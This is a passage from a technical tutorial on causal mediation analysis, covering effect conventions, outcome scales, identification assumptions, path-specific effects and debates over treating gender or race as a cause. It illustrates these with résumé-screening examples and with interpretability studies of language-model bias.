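Robins and Greenland distinguished two indirect effects in 1992, calling the one measured at baseline "pure" and the one measured under treatment "total". Pearl later called the pure one the "natural indirect effect" (NIE). Other researchers use that name for the total one, so one paper can report an NIE of 0.20 and another 0.35 for the same model without either being wrong.

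| Contrast | Value | Name here | Robins and Greenland | Pearl | *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Y(1,M(0)) - Y(0,M(0))$ | 0.10 | NDE | pure direct effect | NDE | PDE | NDE(·0) |
| $Y(0,M(1)) - Y(0,M(0))$ | 0.20 | NIE | pure indirect effect | NIE | PIE | NIE(0·) |
| $Y(1,M(1)) - Y(1,M(0))$ | 0.35 | TIE | total indirect effect | none | NIE | NIE(1·) |

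Nguyen and colleagues avoid the older labels because "total indirect effect" is easy to confuse with "total effect". Their notation clearly shows which value stays fixed, but it is hard to say aloud. From here on, NIE means Pearl's quantity and TIE means the one that includes the interaction, even when a paper uses different names.

Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, chose the other convention so that their parts would add up. If Mia and Lin laughed, it follows that Mia laughed. But if Mia and Lin pushed a rock, they may have done it together, so it doesn't follow that Mia pushed a rock on her own. The study tested whether models notice this difference, which linguists call distributivity. The treatment replaces a verb phrase of the first kind with one of the second kind. The outcome *y*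 is the odds that the model judges the conclusion not to follow, meaning the probability of that answer divided by the probability of the opposite one. The mediators are neurons. Ban and colleagues measure each effect as the logarithm of a ratio of odds:

$$\log\frac{y(1,M(1))}{y(0,M(0))} = \log\frac{y(1,M(1))}{y(1,M(0))} + \log\frac{y(1,M(0))}{y(0,M(0))}$$

The left side is the total effect (TE), and the last term is the natural direct effect (NDE). They call the middle term the natural indirect effect (NIE), but explain that it is Robins and Greenland's total indirect effect. They also note that Vig and colleagues had used the pure indirect effect, which is guaranteed to sum with the NDE to the TE only in linear models.

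The equation holds because of the choice of indirect effect, although Ban and colleagues credit the log-odds definition. The same cancellation occurs with plain differences in probability, and Pearl's NIE would generally leave a remainder on the log-odds scale too. The drawback of their convention is that it doesn't show the interaction separately. In two of their models, the top 1% of neurons was enough to account for the full total effect, but that figure includes any effect those neurons have only in combination with the rest of the network.

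Papers can also report a TIE without naming it. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) replaces a component's output with the one from another prompt and measures how much of the resulting change comes directly from that output. It then subtracts this direct effect from the total effect to get the effect through later layers, which is a TIE by the identity above.

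### The scale of the outcome

All of the effects so far are differences in probability. An analyst could also divide the probabilities or compare their *log-odds*, which are $\log(p/(1-p))$ for a probability *p*. The screening example looks like this on the three scales:

| Effect | Difference in probability | Ratio of probabilities | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDE | 0.10 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
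| NIE | 0.20 | 1.67 | 0.85 |
| INT | 0.15 | 1.13 | 0.66 |
| TIE | 0.35 | 1.88 | 1.50 |
| TE | 0.45 | 2.50 | 1.95 |

Ratios multiply instead of adding, so the total effect is 1.33 × 1.67 × 1.13, which is 2.50 when the factors are not rounded. An interaction can exist on one scale and not on another. If James's probability with the leadership note were two thirds instead of 0.75, the total ratio would be 1.33 × 1.67 and there would be no interaction on the ratio scale, but there would still be an interaction of about 0.07 on the difference scale. It therefore makes little sense to say that a model has "no interaction" without naming the scale.

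In a language model, the log-odds of "Yes" against "No" are the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which equals the model's raw score for "Yes" minus its raw score for "No". Researchers call the raw scores *logits* and the result a *logit difference*. Unlike a probability, a logit difference has no upper or lower limit, so researchers can use it to measure changes in an answer whose probability is already close to 0 or 1.

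In the distributivity study, one model, DeBERTa-v2-xlarge, judged that the conclusion followed for every pair of sentences, whichever kind of verb phrase the pair contained, so counting changed answers would have shown no effect. But on the log-odds scale, Ban and colleagues found an average total effect of 0.856, which means that changing the verb phrase multiplied the odds of the other answer by about 2.4.

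The choice of scale can also reverse a ranking. Suppose component P raises the probability of an interview from 0.50 to 0.60 on one résumé and has no effect on another. Component Q has no effect on the first résumé but raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.05 on the second. Averaged over both résumés, P has the larger effect in probability (0.05 against 0.02), but Q has the larger effect in log-odds (0.83 against 0.20). This can happen whenever an analyst averages over inputs with different starting probabilities, as nearly every study does. It cannot happen on a single résumé where both components start from the same probability, because all three scales rise together.

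Researchers have not settled on one scale for measuring effects. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) gives a model scrambled word pairs such as "House → Cold", inserts a component's average activation from prompts with genuine opposites, and measures the rise in the probability of the correct answer. This is easy to interpret, but a component that raises that probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a measured effect of less than 0.01, even though it makes the answer 100 times more likely. For questions with four options, *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* takes the change in the correct option's logit and subtracts the average change over all four. If the correct option's logit rises by 2 and the others stay the same, the result is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If all four rise by 2, the result is zero, which is appropriate because the model's preference among them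 has not changed.

Vig and colleagues used the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she". After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. They define the total effect as the second ratio divided by the first, minus 1, which is 92.6. The share of "he" among the two pronouns rises from 12% to 93%, or by 81 percentage points. If another prompt had started at a ratio of 0.01 and ended in the same place, its effect would be about 1,300 on their scale but 92 points as a share. A few prompts with very low starting ratios can therefore dominate the average. Vig and colleagues report that their findings held when they repeated their analyses with other measures, including differences in normalised probabilities. Other studies should make the same check.

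The share of an effect that passes through a mediator can also change with the scale. Logistic regression has a particular version of this problem, because adding the mediator can change the scale of all the other coefficients. Rijnhart, Twisk and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of logistic-regression based methods for simple mediation analysis*, note that such changes often distort both the indirect effect and the proportion mediated.

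### Which texts to average over

An average effect also depends on whose résumés go into it. Suppose half of the employer's applicants want engineering jobs and half want nursing jobs. A man's name raises the probability by 0.45 on every engineering résumé and by 0.05 on every nursing résumé. Men send in 80% of the engineering applications and 20% of the nursing ones. There are then three averages to choose from:

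- Over all résumés, the effect is 0.25. This describes how sensitive the model is to names across its whole workload.
- Over the treated résumés, the ones that really have a man's name, it is 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.37. This is how much the men gained from their names.
- Over the résumés with a woman's name, it is 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.13. This is how much the women would have gained from a man's name.

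If the women complain that the system has harmed them, the last number is the relevant one, even though it is the smallest.

If a treatment has the same effect on everyone, none of these averages depends on how common the treatment is, but some other measures do. *Direct and Indirect Effects – An Information Theoretic Perspective* (Schamberg, Xie and colleagues, 2020) compares the effect of winning the lottery on a person's spending with the effect of the lottery as a whole. Winning has a large effect, but a measure based on the information that one variable carries about another will be close to zero for the lottery, because almost nobody wins. An auditor using such a measure could miss a severe penalty for a very rare surname.

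Studies of a network's components often select their inputs too. Vig and colleagues used WinoBias, whose sentences each contain a pronoun that could refer to either of two occupations. For their main results, they removed every sentence with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of those with a positive one. This is reasonable for finding where in the network an effect travels, because there is nothing to trace in a sentence without the effect, but it is a poor way to measure how biased a model is. The filter raised the average effect from 0.012 to 0.118 in the smallest GPT-2 model and from 0.660 to 1.049 in the largest. The largest model's effect was about 9 times the smallest's with the filter and 55 times without it.

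Even the ranking of models by average effect can depend on which examples are selected. In a separate test with sentences about people's jobs, Vig and colleagues found an average effect of 155 for the smallest model and 121 for GPT-2 medium on stereotypically female professions. On stereotypically male professions, the average was 23 for the smallest model and 95 for GPT-2 medium.

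## Checking whether the effect can be identified

In the screening example, the auditor could put either note beside either name. Suppose instead that the employer hands over only a log of past applications, showing each applicant's name, whether the note mentioned leadership and whether the system recommended an interview. The natural effects depend on what the system would recommend for a résumé under James's name with the note that the same résumé would have had under Emily's name, and no row of the log contains that.

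An effect is *identifiable* if the data determine it under stated assumptions. In Pearl's definition, this means that any two causal models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same data must also give the same effect. If two such models can give different effects, collecting more of the same data will not determine which effect is correct.

### Four conditions

Ding and VanderWeele (2016), in *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding*, list four conditions that together let an analyst compute the natural effects from observed data. Below, *C* stands for the covariates in the log, and ⊥ means "is independent of".

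- **No unmeasured confounding of treatment and outcome:** $Y(a,m) \perp A \mid C$. Men may apply more often for engineering jobs, and the system may recommend more interviews for those jobs. James would then do better than Emily even if the system ignored names. If the log records the job, the auditor can compare applicants for the same one.
- **No unmeasured confounding of treatment and mediator:** $M(a) \perp A \mid C$. If the men in the log have held more management posts, their notes may mention leadership because of the posts and not because of their names.
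- **No unmeasured confounding of mediator and outcome:** $Y(a,m) \perp M \mid A, C$. A résumé that describes running a team is more likely to get a note about leadership. It may also impress the second step directly, since that step reads the résumé as well as the note.
- **Cross-world independence:** $Y(a,m) \perp M(a') \mid C$. Among résumés with the same covariates, the note that a résumé would get under Emily's name must carry no information about how it would do under James's name with a given note.

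Assigning names at random guarantees the conditions on treatment and outcome and on treatment and mediator. It does nothing about a common cause of the mediator and the outcome. Suppose the names are random and neither the name nor the note has any effect on the recommendation. Half of the résumés describe managing a team, and the system recommends 70% of those and 30% of the others. The notes mention leadership at these rates:

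| | Emily | James |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 50% | 100% |
| Others | 0% | 50% |

Among applications with a leadership note, all the Emilys are managers but only two thirds of the Jameses are, so the system recommends 70% of the Emilys and 57% of the Jameses. Among applications without one, the rates are 43% and 30%. The rate for Jameses is 13 points lower in both groups. An analyst who took this gap for the direct effect would also find an indirect effect of +13 points, though both should be zero. The note is a collider because both the name and the management experience affect it. Pearl (2014) explains in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* that adjusting for a mediator only matches cases with equal values and does not physically disable the path through it.

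Cross-world independence is a stranger condition, because it concerns two situations that cannot both occur. Suppose that the note mentions leadership on half of the résumés when the name is Emily and on none when it is James. The system recommends an interview only if the name is James and the note mentions leadership, and even then only for half of the résumés. The NDE is 0.5 if this is the same half that would have a leadership note under Emily's name, zero if it is the other half, and 0.25 under cross-world independence.

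No experiment that uses each résumé once can distinguish these cases. The experimenter can set the name and record the note, or set both the name and the note and record the recommendation, but the averages are the same in all three cases. Ding and VanderWeele therefore call this condition "fundamentally untestable", even for a researcher who randomises both the treatment and the mediator. According to Pearl, researchers largely abandoned natural effects for nine years after Robins and Greenland pointed out the problem in 1992.

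### Pearl's conditions and the dispute over a stricter one

In 2001, Pearl showed what an experimenter can do if cross-world independence does hold, given covariates *W* that neither the treatment nor the mediator affects. Two experiments are then enough. In one, the experimenter assigns both the name and the note at random and records the recommendation. In the other, the experimenter assigns only the name and records the note. The NDE is

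$$\text{NDE} = \sum_{w,m} \big[E(Y(1,m) \mid w) - E(Y(0,m) \mid w)\big]\, P(M(0)=m \mid w)\, P(w)$$

The first experiment gives the difference in brackets, and the second gives the weights. The result for data without experiments also requires that the analyst can work out from the log what both experiments would show.

Pearl also gave a graphical criterion. For cross-world independence, the analyst deletes every arrow that leaves the treatment or the mediator, then checks whether *W* blocks all remaining connections between the mediator and the outcome. In the example with the managers, one connection survives:

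note ← management experience → recommendation

Recording management experience blocks it. The rest of the criterion covers ordinary confounding between the treatment or mediator and the variables they affect, and it allows separate covariates for each relationship. If the graph has no hidden common causes, the natural effects are identifiable. Cross-world independence remains untestable, but the criterion turns it into a claim about which common causes exist, and people who know how the log was produced can debate that claim.

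Many researchers use a stricter condition called *sequential ignorability*, which Imai, Keele and Yamamoto set out in 2010. It requires the treatment to be as good as random after adjusting for pre-treatment covariates, and the mediator to be as good as random after adjusting for the treatment and the same covariates. Pearl objects that this condition is sufficient but not necessary. Covariates can come after the treatment as long as the treatment doesn't affect them, and using two different sets of covariates can sometimes identify the effect when a single set can't.

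In one of Pearl's examples, the analyst must adjust for one covariate to find the treatment's effect on the mediator and for another to find its effect on the outcome. Adjusting for both together opens a new path through two colliders, so an analyst who insists on a single set of covariates would wrongly conclude that the effect is not identifiable. This problem matters less in a randomised study, where only the mediator and the outcome can still have a common cause.

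### The mediation formula

If all four conditions hold without any covariates, the auditor can replace the counterfactuals with averages from the log:

$$\text{NDE} = \sum_m \big[E(Y \mid A=1, m) - E(Y \mid A=0, m)\big]\,P(m \mid A=0)$$

$$\text{NIE} = \sum_m E(Y \mid A=0, m)\,\big[P(m \mid A=1) - P(m \mid A=0)\big]$$

This is the *mediation formula*. *The causal mediation formula (2012)* stresses that it works for nonlinear models and for both discrete and continuous variables.

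Suppose the recommendation rates in the log match the earlier outcome table: 0.30 and 0.50 for Emily without and with a leadership note, and 0.40 and 0.75 for James. The note mentions leadership on 20% of Emily's applications and 60% of James's. Then

$$\text{NDE} = 0.8\,(0.40 - 0.30) + 0.2\,(0.75 - 0.30 - 0.20) = 0.13$$

$$\text{NIE} = 0.30\,(0.4 - 0.8) + 0.50\,(0.6 - 0.2) = 0.08$$

The system recommends 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 61% of the Jameses and 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 34% of the Emilys, so the total effect is 0.27. Subtracting the natural direct effect (NDE) and the natural indirect effect leaves 0.06, which is the interaction. The NDE is the same as in the earlier pile, where James's notes mentioned leadership 70% of the time, because it uses the rate at which Emily's notes mention leadership, not James's.

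Ding and VanderWeele compute the indirect effect with James's recommendation rates instead of Emily's, which gives a total indirect effect (TIE) of 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14. When the conditions hold only within groups, such as applicants for the same job, the auditor applies the formula in each group and averages the results.

The formula gives a number whether or not the conditions hold. In the example with the managers, it gives the false effects of −13 and +13 points.

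### A variable on both the wanted and the unwanted path

Sometimes an analyst objects to one causal path but accepts another that shares part of it. In the earlier résumé graph, a career gap affects the score because the model sees the gap and because the applicant has less experience. An employer might defend a lower score for having less experience but not for the gap itself.

A *path-specific effect* is the effect of changing the treatment's value along the chosen arrows while keeping its baseline value along the others. Measuring the effect of gender through experience alone, with men as the baseline, requires a résumé with the gap that the applicant would have had as a man and the experience that the same applicant would have had as a woman.

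Suppose, as before, that half of the applicants would have a gap as women and a quarter would have one as men. Every gap costs experience, and this time the model takes off 8 points if the résumé shows a gap, reduced experience or both. Two populations fit these facts:

| Would have a gap | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| As a woman and as a man | 25% | 0% |
| Only as a woman | 25% | 50% |
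| Only as a man | 0% | 25% |
| Never | 50% | 25% |

At baseline, applicants lose 2 points on average in both populations. If the gap stays as it would be for a man but experience changes to what it would be for a woman, 50% of applicants lose the 8 points in population 1 and 75% do in population 2. The path-specific effect is therefore −2 in population 1 and −4 in population 2. Even if an experimenter could assign gender at random, they would see the same frequencies of gaps and the same scores in both populations.

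Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a variable like the career gap a *recanting witness* because it changes its story. It behaves as though the applicant were a woman on the path to experience and as though the applicant were a man on the path to the visible gap. A recanting witness has three features:

- a wanted path leads to it from the treatment;
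- a wanted path leads from it to the outcome;
- an unwanted path also leads from it to the outcome.

Avin and colleagues proved that the effect is not identifiable when there is a recanting witness, even with data from every possible experiment on the variables. Without a recanting witness, it is identifiable from experiments as long as there are no hidden common causes. This settled a question that Pearl had left open in 2001.

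The main example is AZT, a drug for AIDS that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Pneumonia affects survival directly and also leads patients to take antibiotics, which affect survival too. This makes pneumonia a recanting witness, so a researcher cannot identify the effect of AZT on survival with only the route through antibiotics switched off. The researcher can identify the effect with only the route through painkillers switched off, because headaches in this graph affect survival only through painkillers.

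The result applies when the functions behind the arrows are unknown. In a linear model, the effect can be identifiable despite the witness. If the model took off 4 points for a visible gap and 8 for the lost experience, and added the two deductions, the effect through experience would be −2 in both populations.

Ordinary direct effects can have the same problem. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes a variable that lies both on a path through the mediator and on a path around it. Suppose the screening system first summarises the résumé, the name affects the summary, and both later steps use the summary. An auditor who wants the direct effect that bypasses the note must decide whether to use James's summary or Emily's. Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti (2006), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments*, consider the natural direct effect undefined in such a case.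 One of their remedies is to treat both variables, here the summary and the note, as a joint mediator.

### What to do when a condition fails

An analyst who doubts cross-world independence can estimate *interventional effects* instead. Each résumé then gets a note drawn at random from those of similar résumés under the other name, rather than the note it would have had under that name. Ding and VanderWeele show that interventional effects don't require cross-world independence and lead to the same formulas, so the auditor would still report a direct effect of 0.13.

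The interventional effect has a different meaning, though. Suppose the covariates don't distinguish two equally common kinds of résumé. For the first kind, the note mentions leadership only under James's name, but the mention has no effect. For the second, the note never mentions leadership, although a mention would add 20 points. James's name never adds points by changing the note, so the natural indirect effect is zero. If the notes were instead drawn at random from those written under James's name, half of the second kind would get a note mentioning leadership, and the average interventional effect would be 5 points.

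Another option is to find a real intervention that separates the routes. Didelez and colleagues imagine a study in which managers decide on promotions using CVs from men and women that all label the applicant as male. Any remaining difference between the men's and women's outcomes comes through qualifications, provided nothing else on the CV gives away the applicant's sex. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory of mediation that needs neither nested counterfactuals nor interventions on the mediator, so later randomised trials can test its claims.

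For an unmeasured common cause of the mediator and outcome, Ding and VanderWeele offer a *sensitivity bound*, which shows how strong the confounder would have to be to explain a result away. It assumes that the treatment is as good as random and uses two numbers:

- *r* is the largest factor by which the confounder could change the chance of a recommendation among Jameses with the same note.
- *s* is the largest factor by which any value of the confounder could be more common among Jameses than among Emilys with the same note.

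The true direct effect, as a ratio of probabilities, is at least the estimated ratio divided by $rs/(r+s-1)$. In the log, the estimated ratio is 0.47/0.34 = 1.38. If *r* and *s* are both 2, the true ratio could be as low as 1.04. For confounding to explain the whole effect, *r* and *s* would both have to be at least 1.38 and the larger at least 2.11. Ding and VanderWeele apply the method to a genetic variant's direct effect on lung cancer, the part that does not pass through smoking. The estimated ratio was 1.72, and the corresponding thresholds were 1.72 and 2.83. The bound can't establish whether a confounder that strong exists, which depends on facts about genes and smoking, or about résumés.

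### Does rerunning the model solve the problem?

An auditor with access to the system doesn't need most of these checks, because Vig and colleagues' argument about rerunning a model also holds for nested counterfactuals. The auditor runs the first step with Emily's name, saves the note, puts it beside James's name and runs the second step. This gives $Y(1,M(0))$ for that résumé. In the example where every experiment was compatible with an NDE of 0, 0.25 or 0.5, running each résumé under both names in this way would show which value is correct.

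The auditor can also identify the effect when there is a recanting witness inside the system, by sending one version of the summary to the first step and another to the second. If the system samples its answers at random, separately at each step, cross-world independence holds for any given résumé. The auditor can confirm this from the code, whereas no experiment on people could confirm the same assumption.

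But the result is exact only for the intervention the researcher made. One intervention by Vig and colleagues, "set-gender", replaces "nurse" with "man", which introduces a gender but also removes the occupation. The result is the effect of writing "man" instead of "nurse", and it equals an effect of gender only if removing the occupation makes no difference. Text edits can go wrong in many other ways, and researchers can't detect these mistakes by rerunning the model.

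The result is also exact only for the prompts the researcher used. Vig and colleagues built 2,873 prompts for their neuron experiments from 17 templates and 169 occupations, and kept only occupations that GPT-2 reads as a single token. Someone who wants to know how the model treats nurses in ordinary writing needs a reason to think such writing resembles these prompts. The choice of prompts can matter a lot. For the largest GPT-2 model, the average total effect was 1.05 on WinoBias and 0.34 on Winogender, even though both collections test which person a pronoun refers to.

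Rerunning the model doesn't show what a mediator represents, either. If replacing a neuron's activation changes "she" to "he", the neuron carries some of the effect of the edit, but it could be responding to gender, to the missing occupation or to how common the word is. A small indirect effect doesn't prove that the model ignores gender, because the residual stream always carries information past any single component.

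### Confounding can return

Researchers who compare different texts instead of two versions of one text need the identification conditions again, even with full access to the model. Activation patching normally avoids this problem by running matched prompts. *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) studies toxic answers across many unrelated prompts, with the topic of conversation as a confounder. For example, political prompts may produce more toxic answers, so components that respond to politics can look responsible for toxicity.

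The study had two models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini, complete prompts from a public dataset, and GPT-4 labelled the answers. The mediators were the models' MLPs. To adjust for the topic, the study weighted the prompts so that their features were roughly unrelated to it, then estimated the indirect effect through each MLP. After the adjustment, more MLPs contributed to toxicity, so the effect was less concentrated in a few MLPs than it had seemed.

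This evidence is preliminary because the topics were just three clusters of prompts with similar toxicity rates (6.6% to 8.7% for Bloomz), and Fotouhi and colleagues had not yet tested whether disabling the MLPs they found would reduce toxicity. The method also requires *positivity*, meaning that any prompt could occur with any combination of activations and topic. This is hard to satisfy because the prompt determines a network's activations. Fotouhi and colleagues compressed the prompts and activations to 25 numbers each, which makes positivity more likely to hold but discards information.

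Their graph also needs care, because it has an arrow from topic to toxicity even though the model receives only the prompt. If the treatment were the complete prompt, the topic could affect the answer only through the treatment, so it would not be a confounder. It becomes one when the treatment is a partial description of the prompt and the topic affects the answer through the rest of the wording.

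Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, provides an example with no interventions on the text at all. The data are 9,830 news articles with ideology labels from human experts, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini before and after fine-tuning. The treatment is an article's sentiment toward a topic, such as Donald Trump, and the mediator is its sentiment toward another topic. With left coded as 0, centre as 1 and right as 2, Chatterjee compared articles at the 25th and 75th percentiles of sentiment toward Trump, with sentiment toward politics as the mediator:

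| Source of the label | Estimated total effect |
|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.135 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.158 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.255 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.316 |

The direct effect accounted for most of the total in every row, and the confidence interval for the human experts just included zero.

All of these estimates are valid only if there is no unmeasured confounding. Chatterjee adjusts for an article's topics but not for the outlet that published it. An outlet that likes Trump may also choose stories and phrases that make its articles look right-wing for other reasons. Chatterjee acknowledges this and explains that adjusting for the outlet would remove much of the variation the estimates need.

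The comparison between annotators has the same weakness. All four labelled the same articles, but the outlet's other habits may affect the models' labels more than the experts', which would look like a larger effect of sentiment. Llama also produced the sentiment scores, so its errors in the scores may be related to its errors in the labels, though that would not explain the high estimate for GPT-4o-mini. For the three models, a researcher could avoid much of this problem by changing the sentiment in an article and running the models again, provided the edit changed nothing else.

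### Do researchers state their assumptions?

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that studies of model components rarely say what their causal claims depend on. They summarise their complaint as "Validation is not identification." A validation measure, such as the change in the output after patching, shows that an intervention had an effect. It doesn't show that the proposed mechanism is the reason. For activation patching, they list three assumptions:

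- The chosen components account for all of the causal pathways.
- Patching does not activate other pathways that are normally dormant.
- The outcome measure captures the behaviour in question.

They cite a 2024 study by Makelov and colleagues as a warning. Patching what looked like the right direction in a model's activations had the expected effect, but so did activating a perpendicular direction. A successful patch therefore didn't show which direction the model normally used.

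Not every claim needs all three assumptions. The NIE through an attention head is well defined even if ten other heads also carry the effect. Researchers need the assumption about all pathways when they make the stronger claim that a set of heads is the mechanism.

Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found that none had a dedicated section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions and four stated none. Five treated a validation measure as causal support without distinguishing the two, and three more did so in part. In a second audit, two people independently coded the same 30 papers. Neither found a dedicated section, and between 19 and 26 papers used validation in place of identification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders.

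These counts are weaker evidence than they look. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, not at random, and only one person coded them. For the 30 papers, the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue. An abstract rarely shows whether a paper has a section on assumptions, so finding none in the 30 adds little to finding none in the ten.

Agreement between the two coders was also modest. On a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, it was 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.56 for what kind of claim the abstract made. Lin and Liu say that the audits do not show how common the problem is across the field. They attribute the low agreement on disclosure to papers stating their assumptions unclearly, but unclear coding rules could also have caused it.

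Lin and Liu's proposal does not depend on the counts. They want papers to state whether a claim is causal, name the identification strategy, list the assumptions, test or stress at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. They concede that such sections could become boilerplate. For the screening system, a useful section would state that the NDE of the printed name is exact for the résumés tested. It would add that calling this an effect of gender requires the names to differ in nothing else the model responds to, such as the age or social class they suggest. An auditor could test that assumption by trying many pairs of names.

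## Deciding what it means to change a sensitive attribute

An auditor who swaps the name on a résumé and reruns the model measures the effect of that swap exactly. To call the result an effect of gender or race, the auditor also has to decide how the text would differ if the person it describes had another gender or race. Statisticians, philosophers and lawyers disagree about this, and some doubt that the question makes sense.

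### One biography, three interventions

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to predict people's occupations from their online biographies, leaving out the first sentence because it names the job. Their hypothetical example is the biography of a nurse called Nancy Lee. The remaining text mentions an honours degree from Lehigh University and years of experience in areas such as weight loss surgery and patient support. Its only explicit signs of gender are one "she" and one "Nancy".

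Suppose a classifier gives this text an 80% probability of describing a nurse. An analyst who wants to know how much gender matters could make any of three changes:

| Intervention | What stays the same | Probability of "nurse" | Effect of gender it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change "she" to "he" | Name, career, wording | 76% | Effect through the pronoun alone (−4 points) |
| Change "she" to "he" and "Nancy" to "Daniel" | Career, wording | 65% | Effect through the explicit markers (−15 points) |
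| Change everything that gender would have influenced | Only what gender does not affect | 23% | Total effect (−57 points) |

Changing only the pronoun produces a man called Nancy, so some of the 4 points may come from the mismatch between name and pronoun. Changing the name as well makes the text consistent. If the analyst's graph treats Nancy's career and how she describes it as the mediators, the 15 points are the natural direct effect (NDE) of gender, because the mediators keep the values they had for a woman.

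The last row requires a guess about the career Nancy would have had as a man. Suppose the analyst believes that 30% of men with Nancy's abilities and upbringing would have had the same nursing career. The other 70% would have done something else, and the classifier would give their biographies an average probability of 5%. The overall average is then 0.3 × 65% + 0.7 × 5% = 23%. Of the 57-point drop, 42 points are the total indirect effect through the career.

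Most of the 57-point drop is not a mistake by the classifier, since a man who became an accountant is not a nurse. The 15-point drop is more worrying, because Daniel is still a nurse and has exactly Nancy's record. But someone who studies how job advertisements reinforce the division of work between men and women might care more about the 57-point drop.

### Can gender or race be a treatment?

Holland argued in 1986 that there is "no causation without manipulation". On this view, a treatment must be something the same unit could have received or not received. An employer could have received Nancy's résumé with another name at the top, but nobody could have assigned Nancy another gender, so her gender is an attribute and not a cause. The statistician David Cox similarly called gender "an intrinsic property of the individual" in most situations, as quoted in *Potential Outcome and Directed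 Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019).

Pearl and others reply that an intervention has to be well defined but need not be feasible. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) explains that the do-operator does not require anyone to carry out the change, so it makes sense to ask about the effects of the moon. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger similarly points out that researchers can estimate the effects of smoking even though regulations stop them from making people smoke.

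This answers the complaint that changing someone's gender is impossible in practice, but it doesn't settle what the change consists of. An analyst could describe any of the three edits to Nancy's biography as do(gender = man), and the results range from −4 to −57 points.

In 2011, Greiner and Rubin proposed studying perceived race instead. Leavitt explains in *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) that this changes the unit of analysis from the applicant to the decision-maker. Researchers then ask how one employer would respond to a person racialised as Black and to a different person racialised as white. This doesn't require changing anyone's race, and researchers can run the experiment by sending out résumés with different names.

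But the treatment is now a perception, which can be mistaken. If an employer rejects a white applicant because they think he is Black, perceived race caused the rejection, but it is unclear whether he was wronged in the same way a Black applicant would have been.

Sen and Wasow suggested in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks", where the sticks are features such as name, neighbourhood and dialect. A researcher can change one feature and hold the others fixed, which gives a separate effect for each. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues point out that changing "Harvard" to "Howard" on a résumé may have a different effect from changing "Greg" to "Jamal", even though both changes make it more likely that the applicant is Black. A researcher who wants a single effect of race has to decide how much weight to give each feature.

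### Features that make up the category

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) raise a deeper objection. They challenge *modularity*, the assumption that each arrow in a causal graph represents a separate mechanism that someone could change while leaving the rest alone. Direct and indirect effects depend on this assumption, because measuring them means switching off one path while another keeps working.

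Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion as an example. Suppose an analyst wants the direct effect of being Catholic on some outcome, with belief in the resurrection, Sunday Mass and the authority of the Pope held fixed. It is hard to say what "Catholic" still means once these are taken out. These beliefs and practices are part of what being Catholic is, rather than causes or effects of it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call such relations *constitutive*. Similarly, a water molecule that loses a hydrogen atom is no longer water, and we cannot assume that it will behave like water.

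They accept that individuals vary. Clara can be a Catholic who never goes to Mass, and an experimenter can easily describe her to an employer. But they claim that if all Catholics gave up Mass and went to synagogue on Saturdays, the category "Catholic" would mean something else and would have different effects.

In the usual graph of university admissions, sex affects which department people apply to. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the association of mathematics with men is instead part of what sex means in our society. They give the example of an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. The officer is unfair and perhaps irrational, but we don't have laws against earlobe discrimination, because earlobes, unlike sex, don't affect people's careers and standing across society. A graph that treats these social patterns as removable effects of sex therefore leaves out what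 makes sex discrimination a special kind of wrong.

The objection to replacing Nancy with Daniel in the biography is that this changes more than gender. Nursing is a typical career for a woman but an unusual one for a man, so changing the gender while keeping the career fixed also changes how well the person fits expectations. Kohler-Hausmann concluded in 2019 that "race cannot be conceptualized as an isolated treatment" in a counterfactual model. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would still draw diagrams, but to show what a category consists of.

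Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, add the problem of judging how similar possible worlds are to ours. In one standard theory, the sentence "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission" is true if Nora is admitted in the possible worlds that are most like ours except that she is not Latina. But people disagree about which worlds those are. Nora might have the same school, neighbourhood and grades, or she might have grown up somewhere else. Whether the sentence is true can depend on which of these worlds is judged to be more like ours.

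Kasirzadeh and Smart also argue that no acceptable theory of race fits the counterfactual. Sceptics deny that races exist, so on their view there is nothing to change. Constructivists hold that race is the product of history and power, which no one can change for a single person. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject the remaining view, that race is a biological trait, as outdated. They do not think studying perceived race helps, because there is no agreed perception of race either.

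Their practical advice is easier to accept than this argument by elimination. Before running a counterfactual, they say, developers should write down what they take race to be, whom they consulted, which features they hold fixed and why, and what harm the choice could do. For a name swap, an auditor could answer these questions in half a page.

### Replies to the objection

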